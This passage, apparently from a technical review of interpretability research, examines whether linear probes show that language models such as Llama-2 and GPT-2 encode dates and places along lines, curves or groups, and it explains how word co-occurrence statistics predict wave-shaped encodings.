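over the training titles, where z is the release date and h the activation. Left unconstrained, the method could choose f = 0 and predict it perfectly, so f must have a mean of zero and a variance of one. After finding the most predictable function, the method looks for the next most predictable one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Modell builds the functions from smooth piecewise cubics, which can take almost any shape, and measures each R² on titles held out of the fit.

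For layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, Modell rotated the top five functions of release date so that each was close to zero over most of the range. The rotated functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with test R² values of 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34. The rotation keeps the functions uncorrelated, so their R² values can be added, giving 1.97. No one-dimensional encoding could produce that total, so the average activations for release dates in this model must span at least two dimensions.

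This is stronger evidence about the song titles than any R² for the year alone, but it doesn't show that the date causes all of the variation. Modell's statistical model assumes that the rest of a title's meaning is independent of its date, which can't be quite right for songs, films and books. If westerns were common in one decade and superhero films in another, the average activation could move in a new direction because of genre.

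To read out functions other than the count itself, Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 logistic probes on the character-count activations, each to distinguish one count from the rest. Six principal components captured 82% of the variance in the probes' weights. If the average activations for the counts had lain on a straight line, the 150 sets of weights would have too, apart from estimation error. The method needs many examples of each value, so it suits quantities with a list of common values, such as counts and release years, but not exact coordinates.

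### Running the regression backwards

Kutluozen and colleagues propose another check, reverse predictivity, which measures how much of the variance in the activations can be predicted from the known quantity. In one simulation, they trained a small network to output two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered the numbers perfectly whether or not training penalised large weights, but the reverse R² was 0.99 with a strong penalty and 0.78 without one. In an untrained network of the same size, it was only about 0.2. A plot showed that this untrained network had bent the flat square of inputs into a saddle.

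This works well as a warning that a probe has captured little of what an activation contains, but it is less reliable for detecting a bend. On the half circle the reverse R² is 0.83. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend dividing such values by a ceiling, the largest share that any encoding of the same number of quantities could reach with those principal components. For one quantity the ceiling is the first component's share of the variance, here 0.84, and the half circle reaches 0.986 of it. Their related measure of spectral concentration, which asks how far the leading components are linear in the quantity, also comes to 0.986. They remark that a quantity encoded faithfully along a curve scores low on their diagnostics. That holds for strongly folded curves, but a half circle passes two of their measures with almost full marks. (They do say that high scores cannot establish a linear encoding.)

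The undivided reverse R² has a different weakness. It can be low even when the encoding is straight, because most of the variance in a real activation is unrelated to the encoded quantity. For DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, Kutluozen and colleagues report an R² of 0.88 when predicting twelve object positions from the activations and 0.18 in reverse. Colour, style and facing direction could account for much of the shortfall, even without a bend. Averaging the activations for each year before running the reverse regression would remove some of this unrelated variance. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest trying their diagnostics on published probes for space and time, but they tested only vision models.

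### Why a model might use a curve

Modell and colleagues offer a reason to expect curved encodings. Each layer of a transformer begins by taking weighted sums of the activation, so the functions of the year it can obtain in this first step depend on the shape of the encoding. Modell and colleagues represent a quantity z between 0 and 1 as a vector of length one. If the layer only has to read z itself, an arc in two dimensions is enough, with one coordinate proportional to z and the other adjusting to keep the length fixed.

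Suppose later layers need every polynomial in z up to order p. The encoding can have one coordinate for each power of z from 0 to p, plus one to keep the vector's length fixed, for a total of p + 2 dimensions. Any such polynomial is then a single weighted sum of the coordinates. The points still form a curve because z alone determines their positions, but the curve spans all p + 2 dimensions.

When years lie on a straight line, a weighted sum can express "later than" but not "close to 1975", because a measure of closeness must rise before that year and fall after it. On the half circle, the weighted sum cos(k(x − x₀)) peaks at x₀, a year set by the choice of weights. The peak is broad, and singling out a decade would need more dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue similarly that one dimension is not expressive enough for character counts and one dimension per count would be wasteful, but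 a rippling curve in a few dimensions keeps different counts distinguishable.

The argument explains why a curve could be useful, but Modell and colleagues present it only as a sensible working hypothesis. Besides computing weighted sums, a layer has nonlinear units that could build a detector for the 1970s from two readings of a straight line, one that switches on at 1970 and another that cancels it after 1979. If a model rarely needed such a detector, the line might take fewer resources than the curve.

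The assumption of fixed length also matters, because rescaling vectors to length one turns a straight line that misses the origin, such as the points (1, t), into an arc. Modell and colleagues rescaled the GPT-2 activations this way before plotting them, so a gentle arc in such a plot may have been straight in the original activations. Rescaling alone cannot explain an arc of more than a half circle, or a curve that needs three or more dimensions.

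Whatever shape a model has learned, a curve that gives later layers many functions of the year will usually give them the year as well, because the identity function, z itself, is one of the polynomials. Modell and colleagues make this point when they explain why linear probes work. Their account of curved encodings predicts that a linear probe will do well, so a good linear probe is not evidence against it.

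### When a two-dimensional feature is really two features

An encoding that spans two dimensions might be two separate one-dimensional encodings side by side. Engels and colleagues wrote a definition to tell these cases apart. They treat a feature f as a vector that varies over the inputs on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that meet at least one of two conditions:

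- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- Mixture: the inputs divide into two groups that do not overlap, and in one of them b is always zero, so that this group needs fewer dimensions.

A two-dimensional normal distribution is separable, because a rotation can always make its two coordinates independent. An encoding with a separate direction for each breed of dog is a mixture, because a dog of one breed has no component along the other breeds' directions. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can make it separable or a mixture.

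The half circle is irreducible under this definition. Under any rotation, a² + b² = 1, so a determines b up to its sign and the two cannot be independent. The arc is not a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points and so cannot contain a larger group of years. A linear probe nevertheless reads the year from this arc with an R² of 0.986. Years on a straight line in the plane are reducible, whatever their spacing, because some rotation makes b constant and a constant is independent of everything.

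Taken strictly, the definition is too sensitive for measured data. An arc of one degree is as irreducible as a half circle, although nobody could tell it from a line in practice. Engels and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with two indices. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reveals about the other and is zero for independent parts, so a low S means that the feature separates well. To compute it for a two-dimensional feature, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle and keep the lowest value. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow straight band:

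M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum is over directions v and offsets c. They set ε to 0.1. A high value suggests that many of the points belong to a simpler feature.

A noiseless arc has infinite mutual information at every rotation, so its measured S depends on the noise and the grid. The mixture index can be calculated, and is about 0.37 for a half circle and 0.22 for an evenly filled full circle. The half circle's index is higher because a band can cover a longer stretch of the flatter shape. This makes a half circle look somewhat more like a mixture, so a search that ranks features by these indices will tend to favour loops over open curves.

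Engels and colleagues ran such a search on 1,000 groups of directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. They scored each group of GPT-2 directions on pairs of neighbouring principal components and averaged the results. The group for twentieth-century years ranked 15th, behind weekdays at 9th and ahead of months at 28th. This supports treating the years in GPT-2 small as more than a line plus an unrelated second feature. But the ranking is relative, and they acknowledge that the indices give a degree of reducibility that may be subjective. The definition of irreducibility is purely statistical, so a model could hold an irreducible curve of years and still compute with only one of the curve's coordinates.

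## Checking whether groups or word associations explain the score

A linear probe can also score highly on activations that only group years and, unlike a half circle, don't keep them in order. Suppose a model has seven perpendicular directions, one for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, and a song's activation contains the direction for its decade but no other information about its date. A linear probe can assign 1955 to the 1950s direction, 1965 to the 1960s direction and so on, and so predict the middle of the right decade for every song.

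If release dates run evenly from 1950 to 2020, their variance is 70²/12. The probe misses only the variance within each decade, which is 10²/12, so

R² = 1 − 10²/70² = 1 − 1/49 ≈ 0.98

The linear probes that Gurnee and Tegmark fitted to songs, films and books scored between 0.788 and 0.885. Matching them takes fewer than seven groups. With k equal groups R² is 1 − 1/k², so a model that only sorted titles into three periods of about 23 years would reach 0.889. (As with the arcs, the calculations here that name no source are direct arithmetic.)

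Such a model does not encode the order of the decades. Its 1950s are exactly as far from its 1960s as from its 2010s, so any order a linear probe finds comes entirely from the labels. The probe would do just as well if a researcher numbered the decades at random. The seven decade averages span six dimensions, so the encoding is far from one-dimensional.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the same worry about their world map. They expected Llama-2 to have a nearly separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A latitude probe could add up these features, weighting each by its country's latitude, and so put every French place at the centre of France. In that case, the model would represent only country membership, and the probe would have learned the geography from the coordinates in its training data. The score would still be high, because most of the variation in latitude is between countries.

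### Holding out whole blocks

To test whether group membership explains the score, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one block of data held out, such as a country or a decade, and tested them on that block. If the activations encoded only group membership, the probe would have learned no value for the missing group's direction and would predict the average of the remaining data. For seven decades with evenly spread dates, that would give a proximity error of about 0.42, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

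They ran a similar test on kinds of name, because a latitude probe might be adding a direction for cities to an unrelated direction for lakes. The table gives proximity errors for Llama-2-70b, first with the block or kind included in the probe's training data and then with it held out.

| Dataset | Block | Block: included / held out | Kind of name: included / held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 / 0.164 | 0.113 / 0.147 |
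| US places | state | 0.121 / 0.188 | 0.173 / 0.203 |
| New York City | borough | 0.262 / 0.433 | 0.266 / 0.322 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 / 0.119 | 0.149 / 0.149 |
| Entertainment | decade | 0.105 / 0.122 | 0.159 / 0.271 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 / 0.200 | 0.144 / 0.219 |

The error for held-out decades was 0.122, far below 0.42, so decade groups alone cannot explain the score for release dates. The results for places were worse, with the error more than doubling for a held-out country and coming close to chance for a held-out New York borough.

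Holding out a decade is a fairly easy test, because a model's groups don't have to follow decade boundaries. If a model had a feature for disco, the probe could learn from songs of 1980 roughly what date the feature indicates, then use it to date held-out songs from 1978. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features with other boundaries could explain their results.

In Gurnee and Tegmark's plots of held-out countries, the probe usually placed a country in the right direction from the average of the training data but at the wrong distance. They call this "weak evidence" that the probes pick up positions the model has learned but memorise the conversion into degrees. But regional groups would produce the same pattern. If the activations for places in Peru contained a "South America" feature, a probe trained without Peru would still place it part of the way from the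 world average towards its neighbours.

The probes mostly worked on kinds of name they weren't trained on. The main exception was entertainment, where the rank correlation still stayed high. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the probe put the held-out names in roughly the right order but shifted all their dates, since books, films and songs are not equally common in every period. This test does little to show whether groups explain the score, because a probe that relied on a country feature shared by cities and lakes would also pass it.

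### Reference points between groups and a scale

Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured a mesh of reference points, an encoding between separate groups and a continuous scale. Suppose the reference points are 1955, 1965 and so on up to 2015, each with its own direction, again at right angles to the others. A song from 1961 is then encoded as 40% of the 1955 direction plus 60% of the 1965 direction. A linear probe can recover every year from 1955 to 2015 exactly, so R² is 1. But the years follow a path that turns sharply at each reference point and spans six dimensions, so a perfect linear readout is more misleading here than for any other encoding considered so far.

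A mesh would also pass the held-out-decade test. Even when the 1970s are left out of training, the activations for songs from the late 1960s and early 1980s contain some of the 1975 direction, so the probe can learn its value. A mesh would produce functions like those Modell found in Llama-2-7b, each covering roughly a decade, but so could a smooth curve through several dimensions.

Gurnee and Tegmark expected larger models to add more reference points and finer levels, such as neighbourhoods within cities. They also suggested studying a model at several stages of training to see whether its separate "is in this place" features combine into a coherent map suddenly or gradually. They did not test the conjecture itself.

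### Scores from word associations alone

A probe can also succeed because names often appear near informative words. Static word embeddings are the simplest way to measure this. They give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so "Paris" has the same vector in "Paris, France" and "Paris Hilton". *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) recovered a rough map of 50 American cities from newspaper word statistics, with correlations of up to 0.61 for longitude and 0.44 for latitude.

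Early language models hardly improved on static word vectors such as Word2Vec. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) fitted linear probes for the coordinates of 3,527 cities and compared their error with that of probes trained on randomly permuted coordinates. The error was 50% lower for Word2Vec, but only 36% lower for GPT-2. Of the five language models they tried, only the larger version of BERT beat Word2Vec, with 56%. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed these weak results to the models' small size, as the largest had 345 million parameters.

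Barenholtz repeated the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures. For each of three sets of 300-dimensional static word vectors, he averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted ridge probes to the averages. The table shows R² on unseen names. The results for each set of static vectors use the names covered by that set, and the results for the two language models use the names covered by GloVe.

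| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Word associations therefore account for a large part of the scores, but the language models score clearly higher. For latitude, the best static vectors explain 59% of the variance and Llama-2-7b explains 88%.

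Much of that gap closed when Barenholtz switched to vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which separate people and places that share a name. These vectors matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7b on year of death. They are still static, meaning that each entry has one vector whatever the surrounding text. They exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the comparison uses only those names. Every method scores higher on them than it would on the full dataset, but this does not seem to favour either the entry vectors or the language models.

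He also tested which words carry the geographical information in GloVe. Removing the directions associated with country names lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for matched random words. Removing those for region or climate words also had a larger effect than removing those for random words. Most of the score remained after each removal, so no single kind of word explains it.

Static vectors also pass part of the held-out test. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and held out each in turn. For those who died between 1600 and 1814, guessing the average date of the other periods would miss by more than 300 years. The median error was 183 years with GloVe and 97 with Llama-2-7b. Predicting dates in a missing period therefore doesn't prove anything beyond word associations, although Llama-2-7b does it much better than GloVe. Both did badly on the earliest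 and latest periods, where a probe has to extrapolate.

With whole continents held out, every representation had an R² below zero for both latitude and longitude. Llama-2-7b did best, but its median error for the longitude of places in the Americas was 152 degrees. The test is harsh because a probe trained without western longitudes has to extrapolate to them. Still, the results confirm Gurnee and Tegmark's conclusion that absolute position does not generalise.

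### The right century, but in what order?

According to Barenholtz, the language models' advantage lies mostly in placing figures in the right century and places in the right country. He expects richer word associations to improve this coarse sorting too. For historical figures, R² measures little besides this sorting. Knowing only whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or later gives an R² of 0.80, slightly more than Llama-2-7b's 0.78. The century of death accounts for 99.6% of the variance, so a probe could scramble everyone within each century and its R² would barely fall.

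Barenholtz therefore measured order within each century by subtracting the century's average from both the predictions and the true dates and correlating what remained. The correlation was 0.12 for Llama-2-7b, 0.10 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.05 for both GloVe and Word2Vec. These low correlations look like strong evidence that the models encode centuries but not the years within them.

They are also what a continuous timeline with large errors would give. Suppose the predictions follow the true date with errors of the same typical size everywhere. If w is the share of the variance that lies within groups, the expected correlation within groups is

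r = √( w / (w + (1 − R²)/R²) )

Here w is 0.004. The formula gives within-century correlations of 0.12 for Llama-2-7b, 0.10 for Pythia-2.8B, 0.06 for GloVe and 0.05 for Word2Vec, almost exactly what Barenholtz measured. A typical error of about 200 years hides differences of a few decades, whether or not the model has anything like a century feature. Pure century groups would give a correlation of zero. Barenholtz correctly describes the advantage as coarse, but his within-century results are no reason to prefer groups to a scale.

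The evidence for grouping is stronger for places. The ordinary probe on Llama-2-7b had a within-country correlation of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country membership could predict and fitted a new probe to the remainder, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The activations therefore contain considerable information about where a place lies within its country, but the weights that best separate countries differ from those that best order places within one. This is consistent with the model combining country features with finer positions, as in a mesh, although noise that differs within and between countries could have the same effect. For historical figures, the same procedure barely changed the correlation (0.12 to 0.13), which again looks more like one noisy scale.

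Word associations explain some of the order within countries and centuries. When Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict beyond country membership, the within-country correlations for Llama-2-7b fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing random directions with the same variance instead left them at 0.54 and 0.52. For historical figures, the within-century correlation fell from 0.13 to 0.03.

Newer models also name countries more accurately than cities. *GPSBench* (2026) reports that models given coordinates named the right country 59–97% of the time and the right city 1–23% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest on both. An internal map with errors of a few hundred kilometres could produce this gap as easily as country labels could, so the result doesn't show how the models store positions.

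### How far the objection reaches

In *Muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had little doubt about Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their conclusion because a correlation with space or time is not a representation of it. Chen and colleagues answered this kind of criticism by editing activations. When they moved a probe's predicted location closer to the city's true one, the model predicted the city's country more accurately. Edits in the opposite direction made it less accurate. This is evidence that the model uses the edited information, which comparisons with static vectors can neither show nor rule out. But the model was predicting countries, so the edits might have worked by strengthening or weakening country features.

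Barenholtz acknowledges that he tested no model larger than Llama-2-7b, and that averaging word vectors discards word order, so his baseline probably understates what word associations can do. He claims only that decoding scores cannot establish that language models represent space and time, not that the models lack such representations. His comparison leaves out the dataset of songs, films and books, which is the most relevant to release years.

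A static baseline tests where the information comes from, not how it is arranged. Word vectors could also hold years along a line, on a curve or in groups, and there are theories about which arrangement word statistics should produce. A good score from GloVe undermines the claim that a language model has built its own map, but it doesn't show whether the model's encoding is one-dimensional.

### Testing a new claim

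A first check on a new result is the probe's correlation within groups. For release dates in Llama-2-7b, where the probe's R² is 0.788, the correlation within decades should be about 0.27 if the model encodes dates on a noisy scale, and zero if it encodes only the decade. The check also needs a second probe, fitted after removing group averages from the activations, because Barenholtz's country results show that the main probe can miss finer order within groups.

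Held-out blocks are most informative when their boundaries vary, for example 1965–1975 as well as the 1970s, and when each error is compared with that of a constant guess. Errors for blocks at the ends of the range should be reported separately. A comparison with static word vectors is easy to add, since Barenholtz has published his code and the comparison doesn't require access to the language model. It should use the same names and the same split as the main probe.

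Shuffling the labels is the most familiar control, but in its usual form it is the least useful one here. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which give each word a random label, and measured how far a probe's accuracy on the real labels exceeded its accuracy on the random ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for such a task memorises the labels it has seen and guesses the most frequent label for new words. Place names and titles are nearly all new at test time, so shuffling every label will give an R² near zero on almost any activations. A higher score would reveal an error in the procedure, but a score near zero doesn't show whether groups or a scale explain the score on the real labels.

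Shuffling labels by group is more revealing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls of this kind to check whether a probe is only detecting how far a model has got in its reasoning. One control assigns a single random label to all states at the same position, and the other shuffles the real labels among those states.

Both controls are easy to apply to years. In the first, the researcher gives each decade a random number, trains a linear probe to predict it, and averages R² over many random numberings. Without noise, seven separate decade directions would score 1, while an evenly spaced straight line would average about 0.16. Each further dimension that the decade averages span adds roughly another sixth, so a curve would also score higher than a straight line. In the second, the researcher shuffles the true years within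 each decade before fitting. Only 2% of the variance in years is within decades, so R² will barely change, and the researcher has to compare within-decade correlations instead.

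## What shape word statistics predict

A linear probe can recover part of a name's latitude or date from static word vectors, although those vectors come only from counts of which words appear near each other. The counts determine the vectors, so it should be possible to calculate what shape the vectors for months or years will form. Karkada and colleagues do this calculation. They find closed loops for cyclic quantities and open curves for historical years, and both shapes span many dimensions even though a linear probe can read a number from them. (Figures below that name no source are again direct calculations.)

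### From counts to vectors

The calculation starts from a large body of text, in this case English Wikipedia. For every pair of words i and j, Karkada and colleagues count how often the two appear within 16 words of each other, give closer pairs more weight, and convert the counts to a probability P_ij. If the words were unrelated, P_ij would equal P_i P_j, the product of their separate frequencies. A normalised matrix M* records how far each pair departs from this:

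M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

An entry of 0 means that the two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and −2 means that they never appear together. If "January" and "February" appear together three times as often as chance would predict, their entry is 1. Unless the departure from chance is large, M*_ij is very close to log(P_ij / P_i P_j), a standard measure of word association.

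In an earlier paper, Karkada and three co-authors showed that training word vectors with Word2Vec is approximately the same as choosing vectors w_i whose inner products w_i·w_j match M*_ij as closely as possible. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only scaled by a constant, the eigenvalue λ, when multiplied by M*. Coordinate n of a word's vector is that word's entry in the n-th eigenvector times the square root of the absolute value of λ_n. If the vectors have 300 coordinates, training keeps the 300 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

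To find the shape the twelve months form, we can take the 12-by-12 block of M* for the months, subtract the averages of its rows and columns, and find the eigenvectors of the result. These are the principal components of the month vectors if the vectors have enough coordinates to reproduce M* in full.

### Why the coordinates are waves

Karkada and colleagues add one assumption, which they call translation symmetry, that the entry of M* for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February should then have the same entry as June and July, and 1850 and 1860 should have the same entry as 1950 and 1960.

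For the months, this assumption is enough to find the eigenvectors. Number the months j = 0 to 11, and write C(d) for the entry of M* for two months that are d apart. Take the wave cos(θj), with θ = 2πn/12, which completes n cycles in a year. When M* multiplies this wave, the result for month i is

Σ C(d) cos(θ(i + d)) = cos(θi) Σ C(d) cos(θd) − sin(θi) Σ C(d) sin(θd)

where the sums run once around the year. An interval of d months forwards has the same C as one of d months backwards, so the terms in sin(θd) cancel in pairs. What remains is the original wave cos(θi) times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue

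λ_n = Σ C(d) cos(2πnd/12)

The same steps work for sin(θj) and give the same eigenvalue. Together, the two waves place the months on a circle. For n = 1 the months go round the circle once a year, for n = 2 they go round another circle twice a year, and so on. Frequencies must be whole numbers because each wave has to return to its starting value after twelve months.

The eigenvalue formula also explains why slow waves dominate. If nearby months appear together more often than distant ones, C(d) is largest at short intervals. A slow wave is still close to 1 at those intervals, so its sum is large, while a fast wave changes sign within a month or two and its terms largely cancel.

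In the Wikipedia counts, M* falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, as exp(−d/σ). If we rescale the year to run from −1 to 1, so that wave n has k_n = πn, the size of each pair of coordinates is proportional to

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²))

If the association falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every three months, σ is 0.5, and the second and third circles have radii 56% and 39% as large as the first circle's. The full shape is therefore a loop that rises and falls as it goes round. Plots of two components show only the circle. Plotting a third adds a coordinate that rises and falls twice a year, which makes the loop look like a saddle.

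### Open ranges give open curves

A range of historical years has ends, so the sum around the cycle no longer works: 1900 has no earlier neighbours in a set that starts in 1900. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for the exponential form. Rescale the years to x between −1 and 1, and let φ(x) be an eigenvector. Because exp(−|x|/σ) satisfies a simple differential equation everywhere except at x = 0, φ must satisfy φ″ = −k²φ, up to a constant that comes from subtracting averages. The solutions are sines and cosines again, but the conditions at the two ends now determine which frequencies can occur:

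- sine waves need tan k = −σk
- cosine waves need tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²)

The solutions are not whole multiples of a basic frequency, so the waves do not line up at the ends and the curve stays open. The formula for the amplitudes a_n is unchanged.

The table gives the first five components for the years 1900 to 2000, assuming for illustration that association falls by a factor of e every 25 years, which again makes σ 0.5. The last column gives the R² of a linear probe that predicts the year from all the components up to and including that row, without noise.

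| Component | Wave | Cycles per century | Share of variance | R² for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sine | 0.73 | 35% | 0.92 |
| 2 | cosine | 1.11 | 20% | 0.92 |
| 3 | sine | 1.62 | 11% | 0.98 |
| 4 | cosine | 2.06 | 7% | 0.98 |
| 5 | sine | 2.58 | 5% | 0.99 |

A probe on three components reaches an R² of 0.98, although the first component accounts for only 35% of the variance and about 26 components are needed to account for 95%. The theory therefore predicts both an accurate linear readout and a strongly curved encoding.

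The first component alone puts some years in the wrong order. It rises until about 1984 and then falls, so the last years of the century overlap with earlier ones. The third component corrects most of this. The cosine waves are symmetric about 1950 and don't help a probe predict the year, but they account for more than a quarter of the variance and make the curve bend.

Researchers have used "ripples" for the wiggles that appear when they plot such curves in three or more dimensions. On this theory, ripples are the higher harmonics, the faster waves further down the list. They are hard to see in a plot of the first two components because each component contains a single wave and the slow waves come first.

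The more sharply association peaks at short intervals, the more slowly the harmonics fade. An exponential has a sharp point at zero, so its harmonics fade slowly. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, only six components explain 95% of the variance in the curve of character counts. This would fit a smoother peak, although character counts are not words and the theory does not strictly apply to them.

### How a weighted sum of waves becomes a number

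Karkada and colleagues use these coordinates to explain why linear probes succeed. A linear probe can give each wave any weight, and a weighted sum of sines and cosines can approximate almost any function of x. The best approximation to x itself is its Fourier series, cut off after the waves available to the probe.

On a loop that runs from x = −1 to x = 1, the series is

x = (2/π) [ sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − … ]

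The n-th term accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance of x, so a probe that uses the first m harmonics has

R² = (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/m²)

This is 0.61 for one harmonic, 0.89 for five and 0.94 for ten. The remaining error is concentrated at the join, where x jumps from 1 back to −1, because a sum of smooth waves cannot reproduce that jump.

A linear probe can therefore read the plain number accurately even from a closed loop. For twelve months, the best R² for the month's number is about 0.63 with the circle alone, about 0.79 with the second harmonic added, and exactly 1 with all six harmonics. So a high R² does not show that December and January are far apart in the encoding.

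The amplitudes a_n do not appear in the formula for R² because an unpenalised probe can compensate for a small wave with a large weight. A ridge penalty limits this compensation. The fast waves have the lowest variance, so their weights shrink most, and the probe behaves somewhat like one with fewer harmonics.

Karkada and colleagues prove that when a probe uses the r leading components, its squared error, as a share of the variance, is at most a constant times r^(−1/D), where D is the number of coordinates (one for a date, two for a place). Halving this bound takes about twice as many components for a date and about four times as many for a place. A place needs more because the waves on a map run in every direction, and only those that run exactly north–south help to predict latitude.

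They tested the rate on Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials they fitted an unpenalised probe to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on the other 60. As r grew, the training error fell at about the predicted rate. The test error jumped when r reached 60, the number of training years, but a suitable ridge penalty removed the jump.

This test applies a proof about loops to years, which form an open range with no jump at a join. For an open range with exponential association, the error without noise should fall much faster, roughly as 1/r³. Agreement with the slower rate probably reflects noise and irregularities in real text as much as the theorem. The qualitative claim that a moderate number of waves gives a good linear readout does not depend on which rate is right.

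### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues first checked the assumption on Wikipedia text, which contained 2.72 billion words after filtering, using a vocabulary of the 25,000 most frequent words. Association between months depended mainly on the interval between them, and the exponential form fitted well except when a month was paired with itself. That exception adds the same constant to every eigenvalue, so it does not change the eigenvectors or their order. Results for years were similar once the researchers added a constant to the exponential.

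They then estimated σ from the counts and calculated the curves. This test is fairly demanding because the predicted shape is not fitted to the word vectors. The vectors for months formed the predicted loop, except that "May" lay off the circle because it is also a verb. They left "May" out when calculating the components. Years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted open curve, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that association in those years no longer depends only on the interval.

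They also took activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, at the end of prompts such as "In the year 1776". The months again formed a circle and the years an open curve. "May" rejoined the circle when the prompt made clear that it was a month, whereas a static vector does not change with context. Gemma processes years digit by digit, and years with the same last digits had similar activations, a pattern the theory does not include.

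The tests covered written years, names of months and names of US states, but not the titles of songs, films and books. For the states, a two-dimensional version of the theory predicted slow waves across the map. A title such as "Bohemian Rhapsody" could become associated with a date in the same way, through the words that appear near it, but a model has to combine the title's tokens before the association can help. The theory gives a reason to expect a curve for release dates, but it is not evidence that Llama-2 has one.

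### Removing the months from the counts

To test whether the months form a circle simply because texts often mention neighbouring months together, Karkada and colleagues set every entry of M* between two months to zero, as if the months were unrelated. (Their abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but the experiment edits the matrix, not the text.) They then computed vectors with 1,000 coordinates. The months, with "May" again left out of the component analysis, still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the original values of the entries that had been set to zero.

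The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often near "August". If each word has a peak season, and two words appear together more often when their seasons overlap, then their association depends only on the gap between the peaks. Translation symmetry then follows without a separate assumption, and it extends to every seasonal word.

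This also explains why the number of coordinates matters. Vectors with 25,000 coordinates, one for each word in the vocabulary, could reproduce M* in full, including the artificial zeros, but vectors with 1,000 keep only the strongest eigenvectors. The edit changes only 144 entries, while the eigenvalues for a shared property such as season grow with the number of words that have it, so when many words are seasonal, the edit is too small to disturb the leading waves.

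A smaller version confirmed that the information came from seasonal words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the twelve months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, as expected for words with no season. Using additional words improved the reconstruction, and words chosen for their seasonality worked better than random ones.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the circle depends on many words at once. If years work as months do, anyone who looked for the origin of the year curve by deleting every passage that mentions two years together would find most of the curve still in place, because names, events and technologies also belong to particular periods. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the argument extends to geography, but they ran the deletion only for months.

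### Where the theory stops

The proofs apply to static word vectors and do not show that a transformer must arrange its activations in the same way. Karkada and colleagues cite work showing that language models learn simple pairwise statistics before more complex ones, which makes it plausible that the pairwise statistics have a lasting influence. They leave open how context changes the shapes.

The main results rely on the simplifying assumption that M* has no negative eigenvalues. This assumption fails even for word vectors, since about half of the eigenvalues are negative in the Wikipedia data. The theory still predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes well, but its predictions of their absolute sizes are usually wrong. An appendix replaces the assumption with a weaker one that allows negative eigenvalues, although it is harder to estimate from counts.

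Exact formulas also require evenly spaced points. States on a map are not evenly spaced, so the researchers had to compute their eigenvectors numerically. The years may not be evenly spaced either. Under the logarithmic spacing that Modell and colleagues fitted to GPT-2 small, association would depend on the ratio of two ages rather than the number of years between them. The two groups studied different models and periods, so each description could hold for the cases it was tested on.

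*Group-invariant statistics determine embedding geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to symmetries other than shifts along a line or around a cycle. A symmetry here is any rearrangement of a set of words that leaves M* unchanged, such as shifting the months around the calendar. These rearrangements form a mathematical group, and each group has its own set of basic patterns, which take the place of sines and cosines. The counts determine how large each pattern is.

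Their new test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Music theorists have long known that these chords are related to one another by moving every chord by the same interval or turning every chord upside down. If these moves left M* exactly unchanged, 19 numbers would describe it instead of 300. Those 19 numbers accounted for 82% of its variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The predicted positions formed the circle of fifths and matched the chord vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

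For points on a sphere, the symmetry is rotation, and the patterns are spherical harmonics. These come in sets of three, five, seven and so on. The first set is the x, y and z coordinates, and the later sets vary more finely across the sphere. Storan and colleagues apply this to how language models represent the positions of stars. They acknowledge that most sets of words will have no such symmetry, and that they chose months, chords and stars because the counts for those words have it.

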